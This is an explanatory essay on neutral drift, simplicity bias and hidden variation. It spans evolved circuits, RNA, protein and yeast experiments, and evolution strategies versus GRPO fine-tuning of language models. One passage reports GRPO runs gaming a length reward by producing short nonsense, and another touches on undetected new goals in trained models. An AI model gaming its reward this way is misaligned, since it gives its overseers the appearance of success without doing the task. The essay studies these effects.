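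These experiments did not show that the bias causes trained networks to generalise, since some other property of the networks could be responsible. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested this by varying the strength of the bias, using a type of network in which a wider spread of starting weights weakens the bias toward simple functions. They trained each network on 64 of the 128 rows until it made no errors, then tested it on the other 64.

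About 18 billion billion (2⁶⁴) functions fit the training rows. A learner that picks one at random does no better than chance on the other rows, as in the robot's lookup table. When the target function was simple, the strongly biased networks did much better than chance and significantly better than the weakly biased ones. When the target was very complex, all the networks did badly. Counting the functions that fit the data would therefore have predicted the trained networks' behaviour poorly, which also matters for arguments that count the possible goals of a trained system.

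Mingard and colleagues estimate that even in the weakly biased networks, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. This was not enough to make simple functions the most likely outcome overall, because the number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K. If each function's probability is proportional to 2^(−K), the two factors cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely. A slightly weaker bias can therefore leave a learner with mostly complex functions. For example, if the probability falls only as 2^(−0.9K), functions with a complexity of 100 bits are together about 1,000 times as likely as those with a complexity near zero.

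Training data counteract the bias when it favours the wrong function. Mingard and colleagues approximate the probability that training produces a function as its volume times the probability that it fits the data. A function that is wrong on a share ε of all rows fits m random rows with probability about (1 − ε)^m. With 64 training rows, a function that is wrong on 10% of all rows fits the data about 0.12% of the time. Its volume would have to be about 850 times that of the correct function for training to be equally likely, on average, to produce either one.

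This approximation predicted the main results of gradient training in the small Boolean networks. Volume explains less in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026), a study of image classifiers whose weights could only be +1 or −1. Earlier experiments had given conflicting results on whether randomly sampled networks that fit the training data generalise as well as trained ones. Pakman and colleagues noticed that the negative result came from tiny training sets and the positive one from large ones. They estimated how accurately most networks with no training errors classify new images, and compared this with the accuracy of networks trained by gradient descent. For their basic network on handwritten digits, the accuracies were as follows.

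| Training images | Typical network with no training errors | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |

Guessing among ten digits would be right 10% of the time, so volume alone produces considerable generalisation. Gradient descent does better, though its advantage fell from 30 percentage points to 13.5 as the training set grew. The advantage also shrank with more data in most of the other networks and datasets. The experiments do not show whether it would disappear with larger training sets or with ordinary continuous weights.

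### When the simple rule is wrong

A bias toward simple functions helps if the intended behaviour is simple. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a simple solution to a difficult problem probably relies on superficial features that work in training but fail elsewhere. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) notes that neural networks tend to favour simple hypotheses even when more complex and possibly more robust ones fit the data equally well.

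The two-gate robot shows how this can happen. Suppose the designer wants the example policy but tests only the eight arrangements with a lamp in front or behind, but not both. The robot earns a point whenever it drives toward a lamp in front or stays put with a lamp behind. Of the 6,400 circuits, 400 earn the maximum of 8 points.

| Rule | Circuits with the top score | In total darkness |
|---|---|---|
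| Drive if there is a lamp in front | 168 | stays |
| Drive if there is no lamp behind | 168 | drives |
| Drive if there is a lamp in front and none behind | 16 | stays |
| Nine other rules | 48 | 32 drive, 16 stay |

The first two rules are equally simple and have equally many circuits, so the bias toward simple rules favours neither. Both are much more common than the intended rule, which makes up only 4% of the total. Of the 400 circuits, 200 drive off in the dark, so the bias gives the designer only an even chance of the intended behaviour on this input.

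Two new trials would help, one in total darkness and one with lamps only in front and behind. If the designer rewards staying put in both, 24 circuits keep the top score, and 16 of them compute the intended rule. More trials of the existing kind would not help, because the evaluation already includes every arrangement with a lamp on exactly one of the two sides.

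## Hidden variation in molecules and cells

Half of the top-scoring circuits in the last example drive off in the dark, and living populations contain similar hidden differences. Cryptic genetic variation has no effect on fitness in one environment but affects it in another, or after a further mutation. Biologists can let this variation build up in the laboratory, then change the environment and measure what happens.

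A cryptic variant may behave differently as soon as the environment changes, like a robot with a flipped darkness entry when the lights go out. It may instead behave like its relatives in the new environment but need fewer mutations to do well there. In Raman and Wagner's neutral walks, for example, a circuit's function never changed, but the functions it could reach with one mutation did.

### An RNA enzyme with a new substrate

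A ribozyme is an RNA molecule that speeds up a chemical reaction. In *Cryptic genetic variation promotes rapid evolutionary adaptation in an RNA enzyme*, Hayden, Ferrada and Wagner (2011) evolved a ribozyme that cuts RNA strands. In each generation they introduced about one random mutation per molecule, then kept the molecules that could still cut the usual substrate. They ran two lines for ten generations, line A under ordinary conditions and line B with formamide, which makes folded RNA less stable.

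Both lines ended with about the same average activity as they started with, but fewer than 1% of the sampled molecules still had the original sequence. Mutations built up at 35 positions in line A and at only 19 in line B, which suggests that line B's harsher conditions left a smaller plateau.

Hayden and colleagues then switched both lines to a substrate with a sulphur atom at the cutting site, on which the original ribozyme works less well. For comparison, they started a fresh line from the original population. They selected all three lines for activity on the new substrate for eight generations, at a much lower mutation rate of about 0.16 mutations per molecule per generation, and all three improved. By the fifth generation, line A had adapted about eight times as fast as the fresh line, and line B about six times as fast. The gap was widest in that generation, and there was only one line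 of each kind, so the exact multiples are less reliable than the finding that lines A and B adapted faster.

Much of line B's improvement came from a genotype with four mutations, which raised the reaction rate on the new substrate from 0.20 to 0.46 per minute. After eight generations, 23% of line B had all four mutations, compared with 0.2% of the fresh line. At 0.16 mutations per generation, a lineage in the fresh line gains only about 1.3 mutations in eight generations, so few could have gained four.

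Before the switch, none of the sampled molecules in line B had all four mutations, but some already had two or three. Three of the mutations had no significant effect on the usual substrate when tested individually, and the fourth reduced activity by about a third. Ten generations of nearly neutral change had therefore brought part of the population close to a good solution for a task it had never faced.

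The most successful genotype in line A lacked seven adjacent letters and had seven other changes. On its own, it could not cut the new substrate. It became active only when the researchers mixed it with working ribozymes, probably because it formed a complex with them. By the last generation it made up 31% of the line. Selection for cutting had favoured a molecule that depends on others to cut, which is an unexpected way to earn the reward, but the molecule spread only after the reward had changed.

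### Fluorescent proteins held to one colour

The Santa Fe Institute's *Hidden genetic variations power evolutionary leaps* (2019) describes a similar experiment by Jia Zheng, Joshua Payne and Andreas Wagner on a yellow fluorescent protein in the bacterium *E. coli*. They repeatedly mutated the gene and discarded every cell outside a narrow range of yellow. They then selected for green in these populations and in controls that had no such store of mutations. The populations with hidden variation evolved greener proteins, by several routes that the controls did not take. A neutral history can therefore affect which solution a population finds as well as how quickly it finds one.

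A follow-up experiment complicates the role of drift. In *Selection enhances protein evolvability by increasing mutational robustness and foldability*, Zheng, Guo and Wagner (2020) varied how strictly they selected for yellow during the first four generations, then selected all populations equally strictly for green. Each treatment had four replicate populations.

| Selection for yellow | Cells kept per generation | Yellow brightness after four generations | Later adaptation to green |
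|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | about 20% | up 92.5% | fastest |
| Weak | about 65% | lower than at the start, then steady | slower |
| None | all | below 5% of the original | slowest |

The weakly selected populations had accumulated more genetic diversity than the strongly selected ones, yet they adapted more slowly. Only two mutations shifted the colour to green, and before the switch both were rarer in the strongly selected populations. The strongly selected populations still adapted faster because their proteins folded more reliably and tolerated mutations better. Proteins acquired an average of 0.84 amino acid changes per generation, so a mutation toward green could spread only if the protein still worked despite the other mutations that came with it. When Zheng and colleagues mutated all the populations again, bright green variants were 3.8 times as common in the strongly selected populations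 as in the weakly selected ones, and 326 times as common as in the unselected ones.

Populations that drifted more therefore did not adapt faster. The brightness of the strongly selected populations nearly doubled, so they were not on a plateau. Selection that raises the present reward can also change how a population responds to a later reward.

Past natural evolution can have a similar influence. In *Cryptic genetic variation shapes the adaptive evolutionary potential of enzymes*, Baier, Hong and colleagues (2019) took four related versions of an enzyme and selected each for the same new function. The four reached different outcomes, and one that started with low fitness ended with significantly higher fitness than the others. Performance just after a change of task can therefore be a poor guide to what further selection will produce.

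In all these experiments, the new behaviour spread because the researchers selected for it. The equivalent for a controller is retraining on a new task, where past drift could affect how fast the controller learns and which solution it finds. None of these experiments tested the separate claim that a controller will begin to do something harmful while its task and reward stay the same.

### Differences that appear without new selection

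Some cryptic variation shows up as soon as conditions change. The protein Hsp90 helps other proteins fold and can hide the effects of mutations in them. The 2026 review *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes Rutherford and Lindquist's finding that stress on this system in fruit flies released this hidden variation, and the flies developed a range of altered body forms. This resembles the robot in the dark more closely than the ribozymes do, because the variants already differed in how they would respond.

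*Increased adaptive potential in novel environments can be predicted from genetic variance* (2026) found that genetic differences in fitness increased when two species of *Senecio*, a genus of the daisy family, grew in novel environments. Gene variants that are neutral at home but have strong effects elsewhere could explain the increase, although the study did not identify them. Larger differences in fitness mean that some genotypes do better than others, so they do not imply that hidden changes are generally harmful.

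A further mutation can expose a cryptic variant even if the environment stays the same. Suppose two identical gates feed an OR gate. A mutation that turns one of them permanently off does not change the output, but a second mutation that turns off the other loses the signal. Tomato plants have pairs of genes that partly back each other up in this way. Zebell, Martí-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Cryptic variation fuels plant phenotypic change through hierarchical epistasis*, made seven alterations to the DNA that controls the gene *EJ2*. All seven made the flower clusters branch in plants without a working copy of its partner gene, *J2*, but none did in plants with one.

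Zebell and colleagues then combined mutations in this pair and in a second pair of genes, producing 216 genotypes, and counted branches in 35,606 flower clusters. They found two effects that testing mutations one at a time would have missed. Combining an altered *EJ2* with a broken *J2* gave roughly 6 to 17 times the branching predicted by multiplying their separate effects. Mutations in one pair also masked the effects of mutations in the other. One combination in the second pair increased branching 81-fold in plants whose first pair was intact, but only 2.5-fold in plants whose first pair was badly damaged.

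### Gene circuits built in bacteria

The gene-circuit plateaus in earlier sections were all in computer models. In *Robustness and innovation in synthetic genotype networks*, Santos-Moreno, Tasiudi and colleagues (2023) built more than twenty circuits in living *E. coli*. Each has three genes, labelled orange, blue and green, that can repress one another. The sugar arabinose switches on the orange gene. In the starting circuit, orange represses blue and green, and blue represses green. Blue keeps green low when there is little arabinose, and orange keeps it low when there is a lot, so green peaks at intermediate concentrations, a response the researchers call a green stripe.

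They then changed one part at a time, by adding or removing a repression, altering its strength, or swapping a promoter, the stretch of DNA that sets how active a gene is. Several circuits with different wiring still produced a green stripe, and single changes connected them. Some stripes were lower or peaked at a higher concentration, so they count as one phenotype only because the definition allows such differences.

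One change that preserved the stripe allowed a later mutation to produce a very different behaviour. In the starting circuit, a stronger promoter for the blue gene shifts the green stripe without removing it. The researchers also made a version in which green represses orange. It still has a green stripe, but the three genes now form a loop in which each represses the next. With a stronger blue promoter, this version oscillates, with its genes switching on and off in turn.

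The order of changes can matter too. In one circuit with a blue stripe, adding a repression and then strengthening another kept the stripe at every step. In the reverse order, the intermediate circuit had no stripe.

Santos-Moreno and colleagues used a mathematical model to study more circuits than they had built. They fitted it to some of their measurements and checked it against others. Three genes can repress one another in six ways, and there are 20 + 15 + 6 + 1 = 42 ways to choose at least three of these repressions. With the available parts, this gives 1,873,152 circuits. In the model, about 10% produce a green stripe, 10% produce a blue stripe and 80% produce neither. Each of the three groups forms a single connected network.

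These percentages depend on the choice of parts. The wiring with all six repressions can use the most combinations of parts, and its 746,496 circuits make up 40% of the total. In the model, a "mutation" replaces a whole part, which can change 20 letters of DNA at once, so the networks might break up if only single letters could change. The experiment shows that neutral paths exist in living cells, but the researchers assembled the circuits themselves, so no population drifted along those paths.

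### The same trait from a different mechanism

In developmental system drift, related species keep a trait while the genetic mechanism behind it changes. A well-documented example comes from yeasts, which have two mating types, *a* and *α*, and a third type of cell, *a/α*, that forms when an *a* cell mates with an *α* cell. A small group of genes has to be on in *a* cells and off in *α* and *a/α* cells.

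*Protein modularity, cooperative binding, and hybrid regulatory states underlie transcriptional network diversification* (Baker, Booth and colleagues, 2012) describes two ways yeasts turn on a set of genes only in *a* cells. In the common ancestor of many yeasts, an activator found only in *a* cells switched the genes on. In baker's yeast, the genes are on by default, and a repressor found only in *α* and *a/α* cells switches them off. The two rules give the same result in every normal cell type and differ only when something interferes with the cell.

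| Cell | Activator, in species that have it | Repressor | Genes under the ancestral rule | Genes in baker's yeast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | present | absent | on | on |
| *α* | absent | present | off | off |
| *a/α* | absent | present | off | off |
| *α*, repressor deleted | absent | absent | off | on |

In *Protein-coding changes preceded cis-regulatory gains in a newly evolved transcription circuit*, Britton, Sorrells and Johnson (2020) made the last row's deletion in *Wickerhamomyces anomalus*, a yeast that still follows the ancestral rule. The genes stayed off, and the *α* cells mated normally. When they deleted the activator from *a* cells instead, mating fell to less than 0.2%. The deletions are untested inputs that show which rule a species follows.

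The genes could stay correctly regulated while the mechanism changed. Baker and colleagues found that some species passed through a hybrid state in which the activator and the repressor both worked, which gives the same pattern in all three cell types. Baker's yeast later lost the activator, while the dairy yeast *Kluyveromyces lactis* lost the repressor's effect on these genes and returned to the ancestral rule.

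The repressor had also acquired the necessary protein contacts long before it controlled these genes. Britton and colleagues found that *W. anomalus* uses the same contacts to repress a different group of genes, which other yeasts repress without those contacts. They think this earlier change was probably neutral, since it has no obvious advantage, but they could not rule out that it was adaptive. The evidence that the pattern stayed the same is therefore stronger than the evidence that drift alone changed the mechanism.

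The same caution applies to more recent examples. *Developmental system drift and modular gene regulatory networks shape gastrulation in Acropora* (2025) reports that two coral species have similar-looking embryos but markedly different gene activity. *Comparative transcriptomics in serial organs uncovers early and pan-organ developmental changes* (2025) compared developing molars in mice and hamsters. The lower molars have kept a similar shape, while the upper molars have changed more. Yet the activity of 21.4% of genes over time has diverged in the lower molars, compared with 17.5% in the upper molars. Upper and lower molar development evolved together, so some of the changes in lower molar development may be side effects of selection on the upper teeth.

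A simulation can remove much of this uncertainty because the researcher sets the reward. In *System drift in the evolution of plant meristem development*, van der Jagt, Oud and Vroomans (2026) evolved gene networks that control the growing tip of a plant shoot. The reward depended on where 2 of the 14 genes were active. After 50,000 generations, they made five copies of each of the eight best populations and let the copies evolve separately for another 50,000. They set aside two of the eight groups because their fitness was still rising. Fitness stayed roughly flat in the other six.

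Even connections that had lasted for thousands of generations disappeared during this period. In one lineage, gene 0 activated gene 8, and removing that connection would have greatly reduced fitness. Gene 5 then began to activate gene 8 as well, which made the old connection dispensable, and the lineage lost it. As in yeast, the new mechanism arose before the old one disappeared.

Van der Jagt and colleagues also tracked genes whose patterns did not directly affect the reward, which the robot experiments did not do. Some of these patterns changed substantially while fitness stayed flat, and others hardly changed. In one group of copied populations, gene 1 kept nearly the same pattern throughout and helped control another gene in every copy. The pattern of gene 2 diverged, and in several of the networks gene 2 was not needed. In this example, a pattern that was not directly rewarded stayed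 stable when the rewarded genes depended on it.

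## Language models trained by random mutation

Unrewarded behaviour can also drift in language models, programs that write text by repeatedly choosing the next word or piece of a word. The genotype is the list of weights, as in smaller neural networks, but a language model has billions of them. Most training methods use gradients, which show how a small change in each weight would affect the reward. Evolution strategies (ES) uses random mutation instead, so much of the theory of drift applies to it.

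### One step of evolution strategies

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used ES to train every weight of models with up to eight billion weights. They started from models that could already hold a conversation and trained them further on one task.

1. Make N copies of the current model, usually 30. To every weight of every copy, add a separate random number from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ, which is around 0.001.
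2. Give all the copies the same problems and compute a reward for each copy. The copies always choose the likeliest next word, so differences in reward come only from the weights.
3. Convert each reward R to a z-score, Z = (R − mean) / standard deviation, using the mean and standard deviation of the N rewards.
4. Move the original model toward the copies with positive z-scores and away from those with negative ones, then discard the copies.

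As a formula, the update is

θ_new = θ + (α/N) × (Z₁ε₁ + Z₂ε₂ + … + Z_Nε_N).

Here θ is the list of the model's d weights, εᵢ is the list of random numbers for copy i before scaling by σ, and α sets the step size.

One task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. ES raised the accuracy of a model with three billion weights from 10.0% to 60.5%. The best result with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization, a gradient method that scores each answer against others to the same prompt) was 32.5%. This lead depends on the set-up. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, found GRPO slightly ahead on most tasks. On Countdown, for example, one model reached 56.4% with GRPO and 53.0% with ES.

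### How it differs from evolving a circuit

ES resembles circuit evolution more closely than gradient training does, because it mutates the whole genotype at random and uses only the score to guide the search. But the (1+4) scheme replaces a parent only with an offspring that scores at least as well, while ES replaces the parent at every step with a blend of all the mutations, without checking whether the result is an improvement.

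The length of each step hardly depends on the rewards. If three copies score 50%, 52% and 54%, their z-scores are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Scores of 52.00%, 52.01% and 52.02% give the same z-scores, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. The squares of the z-scores always add up to the number of copies, N. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) show in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* that, in a model with billions of weights, the learning rate α, N and the number of weights d therefore fix the step length almost exactly. ES keeps taking steps of about the same length even after the reward levels off.

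The exception is an exact tie among all the copies, which leaves no differences to magnify. Cho and Han's *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* analyses how often right-or-wrong scoring produces ties, which depends partly on the number of problems. With 30 copies and hundreds of problems, a complete tie is unlikely unless the model gets nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong.

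Dailey and colleagues also found that ES can improve a model even when every mutant is worse than its parent. This happened for long stretches when they trained language models on Countdown and small Sudoku puzzles, and when they trained a small image classifier. The (1+4) scheme would have kept the same parent throughout those stretches.

Averaging explains the difference. With α at half of σ and 30 copies, the random part of an update is about one eleventh as long as a single mutation. In Dailey and colleagues' model, the harm from random movement grows with the square of its length, so an update does about 1/120 of the harm of a mutation. The mutants' relative scores still show which directions are better, and the benefit of moving that way can outweigh this small harm.

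### The random-walk law

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, divide the movement of the weights into two parts. The reward rises or falls in a few directions (particular combinations of changes to the weights). Selection moves the model toward higher reward in these directions and corrects random steps that overshoot. In all other directions the reward is flat, so the model takes an uncorrected random walk.

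The length of this walk follows from the update formula. For a weight that does not affect the reward, the random numbers ε are independent of the z-scores. One step therefore changes the weight by a random amount with mean zero and variance (α²/N²) × (Z₁² + … + Z_N²). Since the squares add up to N, this variance is α²/N. The variances of successive steps add, so after T steps the total is α²T/N per weight. Adding up all d weights gives

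expected squared distance = α²Td/N.

The formula treats every weight as irrelevant to the reward, which is approximately true when far fewer than d directions in weight space affect the reward.

Hoy and colleagues trained a model with about four billion weights, using α = 0.00075 and N = 30. After 100 steps, the expected squared distance from the starting weights is 0.00075² × 100 × 4,000,000,000 / 30 = 7,500, so the distance is about 86.6. They trained the model on four tasks in succession, with 100 ES steps for each, and measured its distance from the starting weights after each task. They did the same with GRPO.

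| ES steps so far | Predicted distance | Measured, ES | Measured, GRPO after the same tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86.6 | 87.28 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 122.5 | 122.76 | 1.15 |
| 300 | 150.0 | 149.99 | 1.65 |
| 400 | 173.2 | 173.00 | 1.84 |

The prediction has no parameters fitted to the measurements. In a separate run of 500 steps on one task, the squared distance grew almost linearly, 3.6% more slowly than the formula predicts. In a second model, from the Llama family, it grew 2.4% faster than predicted. ES moved the weights between 87 and 107 times as far as GRPO, which barely moves them in directions where the reward is flat.

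This drift differs in two ways from drift in the robot's truth table. First, the chance that an untested row has changed levels off at 50%, whereas the weights can keep moving further from where they started, though doubling the distance takes four times as many steps. Second, the drift depends on population size, unlike in neutral evolution, because ES averages its mutants. Doubling the population size N halves the squared distance.

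The distance is large mainly because there are so many weights. After 400 steps, a typical weight has moved by about 0.0027, less than twice the random change of 0.0015 that Hoy and colleagues gave each weight in every copy. Dailey and colleagues found that random changes of about this size hardly affected an untrained model's average reward on their tasks. They estimate that in a model with seven billion weights, each unit of useful movement comes with about 15,000 units of irrelevant movement. The model still learns because the useful steps continue in much the same direction, while the irrelevant ones reduce the reward very little.

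Hoy and colleagues also tested whether the ES and GRPO solutions are connected by blending the two models' weights in proportions of 25:75, 50:50 and 75:25. The blends' accuracy stayed close to or above a straight line between the two models' accuracies, although the two methods had moved the weights in almost perpendicular directions. This is good evidence that a region of high reward connects the two solutions. Both models had the same starting point, however, so the result does not extend to models trained separately from scratch.

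### What happened to other abilities

The two methods reached similar accuracy on the trained tasks. In separate runs on each task, 100 steps of ES did better than GRPO on Countdown, mathematics and yes/no reading questions. GRPO did better on chemistry, scoring 74.9% against 68.1%. ES used about 3.7 times as much computation as GRPO.

Hoy and colleagues then measured how much each stage of training changed the model's outputs on all four tasks, using KL divergence, which is zero if the probabilities of the model's responses stay the same and grows as they change. For each run, they divided the average change on the tasks not being trained by the change on the task being trained. Across three runs, this ratio averaged 0.533 for ES (standard deviation 0.407) and 0.228 for GRPO (standard deviation 0.108). The difference is only about 1.25 times its standard error, so it could easily be due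 to chance.

The individual measurements are more consistent. In all twelve pairings of a trained task with an untrained one, the median change on the untrained task was larger under ES than under GRPO. All twelve medians come from the same three runs, so they are weaker evidence than twelve independent comparisons would be. The largest single change on an untrained task, however, came from a GRPO run.

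Hoy and colleagues also tested the models on MMLU and IFEval, neither of which was used in training. MMLU tests general knowledge, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, such as those about length and format.

| Test | Questions | Before training | After ES on four tasks | After GRPO on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 77.5% | 73.8% | 78.3% |
| IFEval | 541 | 79.7% | 81.9% | 78.4% |

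Under ES, the model answered about 520 fewer MMLU questions correctly, a fall far larger than the choice of questions could explain. The score dropped further after each task. The rise in IFEval was only about 12 prompts and could be chance. Even if it is real, it shows only that not all side effects of ES are losses.

With ES, the model also lost some of what it had learned earlier. Accuracy on Countdown averaged 74.5% just after training on that task and 64.9% after training on the other three, though the final figure varied widely between runs. With GRPO, it stayed at around 70%. In a single run with the Llama model, ES raised Countdown accuracy from 2.4% to 37.4%. Accuracy then fell to 20.3% during training on the other tasks, whereas with GRPO it rose from 37.8% to 40.3%.

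These results do not isolate drift, because the model was also learning new tasks, and learning one task can directly change performance on another. For example, ES training on Countdown and mathematics raised chemistry accuracy from about 64% to 69% before any chemistry training.

### Decline after the reward levelled off

Abdi and colleagues came closer to isolating drift. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on Countdown and tested it repeatedly on HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text. Under ES, accuracy on Countdown was close to its maximum after about 200 steps, but accuracy on HellaSwag kept falling as training continued, to about 10% below its best level. Under GRPO, accuracy on HellaSwag stayed stable.

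Of the experiments described so far, this one most directly measures hidden change in a trained model while its performance on the rewarded task stays nearly constant. Repeated tests of this kind could also have detected drift in the evolved robots. But Abdi and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment covers only one model, one trained task and one older ability.

Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, suggest that the model overfitted, adapting to peculiarities of its small training set. Abdi and colleagues trained on only 200 problems, as did Hoy and colleagues for each of their tasks. If the model did overfit, selection would have caused at least part of the loss, because the model would still have been changing in ways that raised its training reward. To distinguish overfitting from drift, researchers could continue training from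 step 200 with random numbers in place of the rewards. The weights would move about as far as before, but the model could no longer overfit. If HellaSwag accuracy fell just as fast, drift would be enough to explain the decline.

Ba and colleagues' own results show that a model's weights can move far with little loss of ability. They trained three models on a set of school mathematics problems, and ES moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did. Across five other tasks, average accuracy with a single answer changed by +0.1, +1.5 and −0.5 percentage points.

 

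The average share of problems on these tasks with at least one correct answer in 32 attempts rose under ES and fell under GRPO for all three models. But Ba and colleagues warn that ES may preserve abilities unevenly across tasks and over repeated rounds of training.

Qiu and colleagues found that ES can also change a model's outputs less than GRPO does. They rewarded a model for short answers and measured its KL divergence from the original model on new prompts of the same kind. At almost equal rewards, 0.919 for ES and 0.911 for GRPO, the divergence was 0.81 for ES and 1.59 for GRPO. Hoy and colleagues saw the same pattern in their first stage, where training on Countdown changed the outputs on Countdown by 0.21 under ES and 0.38 under GRPO. The larger changes under ES appeared on tasks outside training, which Qiu and colleagues did not test.

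### Lost ability and new goals

The harm in these experiments is lost ability. Hoy and colleagues found that moving a model along its ES update lowered its MMLU and IFEval scores in much the same way as moving it in a random direction. This would be expected if random noise gradually damages abilities that the current reward does not protect. Tests of knowledge and reasoning are not designed to detect a new goal, which would appear as behaviour that consistently served some other end in many situations.

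Qiu and colleagues' task allowed one kind of unwanted behaviour, because a model could earn a high reward with short nonsense. Some GRPO runs did this when the penalty for diverging from the original model was weak or absent. None of the ES runs did, although they had no such penalty. Qiu and colleagues suggest that ES is less prone to this because it raises the average reward of many perturbed copies, and a trick that works only for one exact set of weights adds little to that average. This proposed effect resembles how large populations gather at mutationally robust genotypes, but one task is weak evidence for a general advantage.

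### Ways to limit the drift

The simplest remedy is to stop training sooner. Hoy and colleagues compared 100 and 300 steps per task. Accuracy on earlier tasks dropped sharply as training moved on with 300 steps, but was much more stable with 100. By the random-walk law, a third of the steps gives 58% of the distance. Stopping early also lowered accuracy on the trained tasks, from 78.6% to 75.1% on Countdown and from 76.5% to 68.1% on chemistry. In Abdi and colleagues' run, stopping when Countdown accuracy levelled off would have avoided the later losses while giving up almost none of the gain on Countdown.

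Larger populations reduce drift without shortening training. On Sudoku, Dailey and colleagues found that the gain in reward per step stopped rising at about 30 copies, while the steps kept getting shorter as they added more. Lowering α should have a similar effect. Halving α and doubling the number of steps, T, leaves the total useful movement about the same but halves α²T, and therefore the squared distance. Doubling either the population or the number of steps doubles the computation.

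Another remedy is to pull the model toward its starting weights, which Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues (2026) call anchored weight decay. In *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies*, they report that it stabilises performance on earlier tasks. They also found that lost performance often recovers during further ES training, and that gradient-based reinforcement learning can cause similar losses. Cognizant (2026), the company whose laboratory developed both this method and Qiu and colleagues' version of ES, describes the anchor as a minimal change to the update rule.

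In a simple version of such a rule, each step also moves every weight a fraction λ of the way back to its starting value. In flat directions, the squared distance then levels off at about α²d/(2λN), the value the random walk would reach after 1/(2λ) steps without this pull. With λ = 0.005 and Hoy and colleagues' settings, the distance would settle at about 87, however long training continued. The pull also reverses useful changes, so a large λ would limit learning.

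*EVA-0* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in image classifiers that keep adapting after release. Random updates made the weights grow and accuracy fall. Periodically steering the search, using a reliable earlier version as a reference point, limited the drift.

Researchers can also search fewer directions. *HYPER-ES* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) starts with several short GRPO runs on different parts of the training data, each of which supplies one promising direction of change. An evolution strategy then searches for the best way to combine these directions in each part of the model. For a model with half a billion weights, this leaves 960 numbers to search, and the weights cannot drift outside the chosen directions. Accuracy was about 1% higher than with GRPO alone, with 10% fewer gradient updates. All six test sets were in mathematics, so these results do not show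 how well the method preserves other abilities.

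## What gradient training does on a plateau

Random mutation changes a genotype whether or not the change affects the reward, whereas gradient training moves each weight in proportion to the slope of the reward. On an exactly flat region every slope is zero, so without noise the weights stop moving. A gradient-trained model can therefore stay in place on a plateau that an evolving circuit would wander across indefinitely. Any movement of the model there must come from something other than a slope in the true reward.

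### When every answer scores the same

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It then makes answers with positive values more likely and answers with negative values less likely. If all the answers to a prompt score the same, every value is zero and the reward produces no update for that prompt.

*Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li et al., 2026) calculates how often a group of answers produces an update under right-or-wrong scoring. If the model succeeds with probability p, a group of n answers contains both a success and a failure with probability 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ. When the model solves a task 5% of the time, 34% of groups of 8 and 81% of groups of 32 contain both. The formula is symmetric, so the same figures apply at a success rate of 95%. At 99%, only 8% of groups of 8 produce an update, so the policy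 moves less as the model masters a task.

Nothing restrains ES in this way, and it moved the weights much further than GRPO in Hoy and colleagues' experiments. About 88% of the weights changed by no more than 0.00001 under GRPO, compared with 2% to 4% under ES.

Several things can still move a model along a plateau:

- Each update uses a sample of the data or of the model's answers, so the estimated slope can differ from zero where the true slope is zero.
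- Rewards can be noisy. Suppose a model gives two correct answers to a prompt, and an automatic checker passes each of them 90% of the time. About 57% of groups of 8 then contain a failure, and each of these groups favours whichever answer was luckier.
- Regularisers add their own slope. Weight decay pulls every weight toward zero, and a KL penalty pulls the model's outputs toward those of a reference model.
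- Momentum continues earlier movement. At the common setting of 0.9, each step after the slope vanishes is 90% as long as the last, so the weights coast for nine times the length of the final step.
- Different inputs share the same weights, so an update for one prompt changes the responses to others.

Momentum soon runs out, and regularisers pull in a consistent direction. Noise and shared weights are closer to mutation.

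### Two equally rewarded actions

The simplest case has two actions, A and B, that always earn a reward of 1. Let p be the probability of A, and let z = ln(p/(1 − p)) be its log-odds. A basic policy-gradient method samples one action, then raises its log-odds in proportion to the reward. With a step size of 0.1, sampling A raises z by 0.1 × (1 − p), and sampling B lowers z by 0.1 × p.

At p = 0.5, z moves by 0.05 in one direction or the other. The mean change is zero, and it stays zero at every other value of p, because

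p × 0.1(1 − p) − (1 − p) × 0.1p = 0.

The policy still wanders, because each update makes the action just tried more likely. From a starting probability of 50%, one of the actions takes about 2,400 updates on average to first reach 90%, and about 24,000 to first reach 99%. Halving the step size quadruples both times.

This drift resembles a neutral gene variant taking over a population by chance. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) applies the same theory to words in a body of text, and shows that a neutral word filling k of M places eventually takes over with probability k/M. Likewise, a variant held by 90% of a population has a 90% chance of taking over, because its share stays constant on average. In the policy, the log-odds stay constant on average instead, so if A starts at 90%, it has only about a 74% chance of reaching 99% before B does.

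The policy also never settles permanently on one action, whereas a lost gene variant cannot return without a new mutation. When A has a probability of 99%, trying A raises z by only 0.001, while trying B lowers it by 0.099, so the expected change is zero. A fair random walk with no end points eventually returns to its start, so the policy keeps returning to 50%, after longer and longer stays near one action.

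Some policy gradient methods can settle permanently on one action. The version of the natural policy gradient that divides each sampled reward by the action's probability keeps raising z by about 0.1 each time the policy tries a likely action. Once A reaches 99%, there is about a 90% chance that the policy never tries B again. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) measures this tendency by how fast the other actions' probabilities shrink if training keeps sampling the same action.

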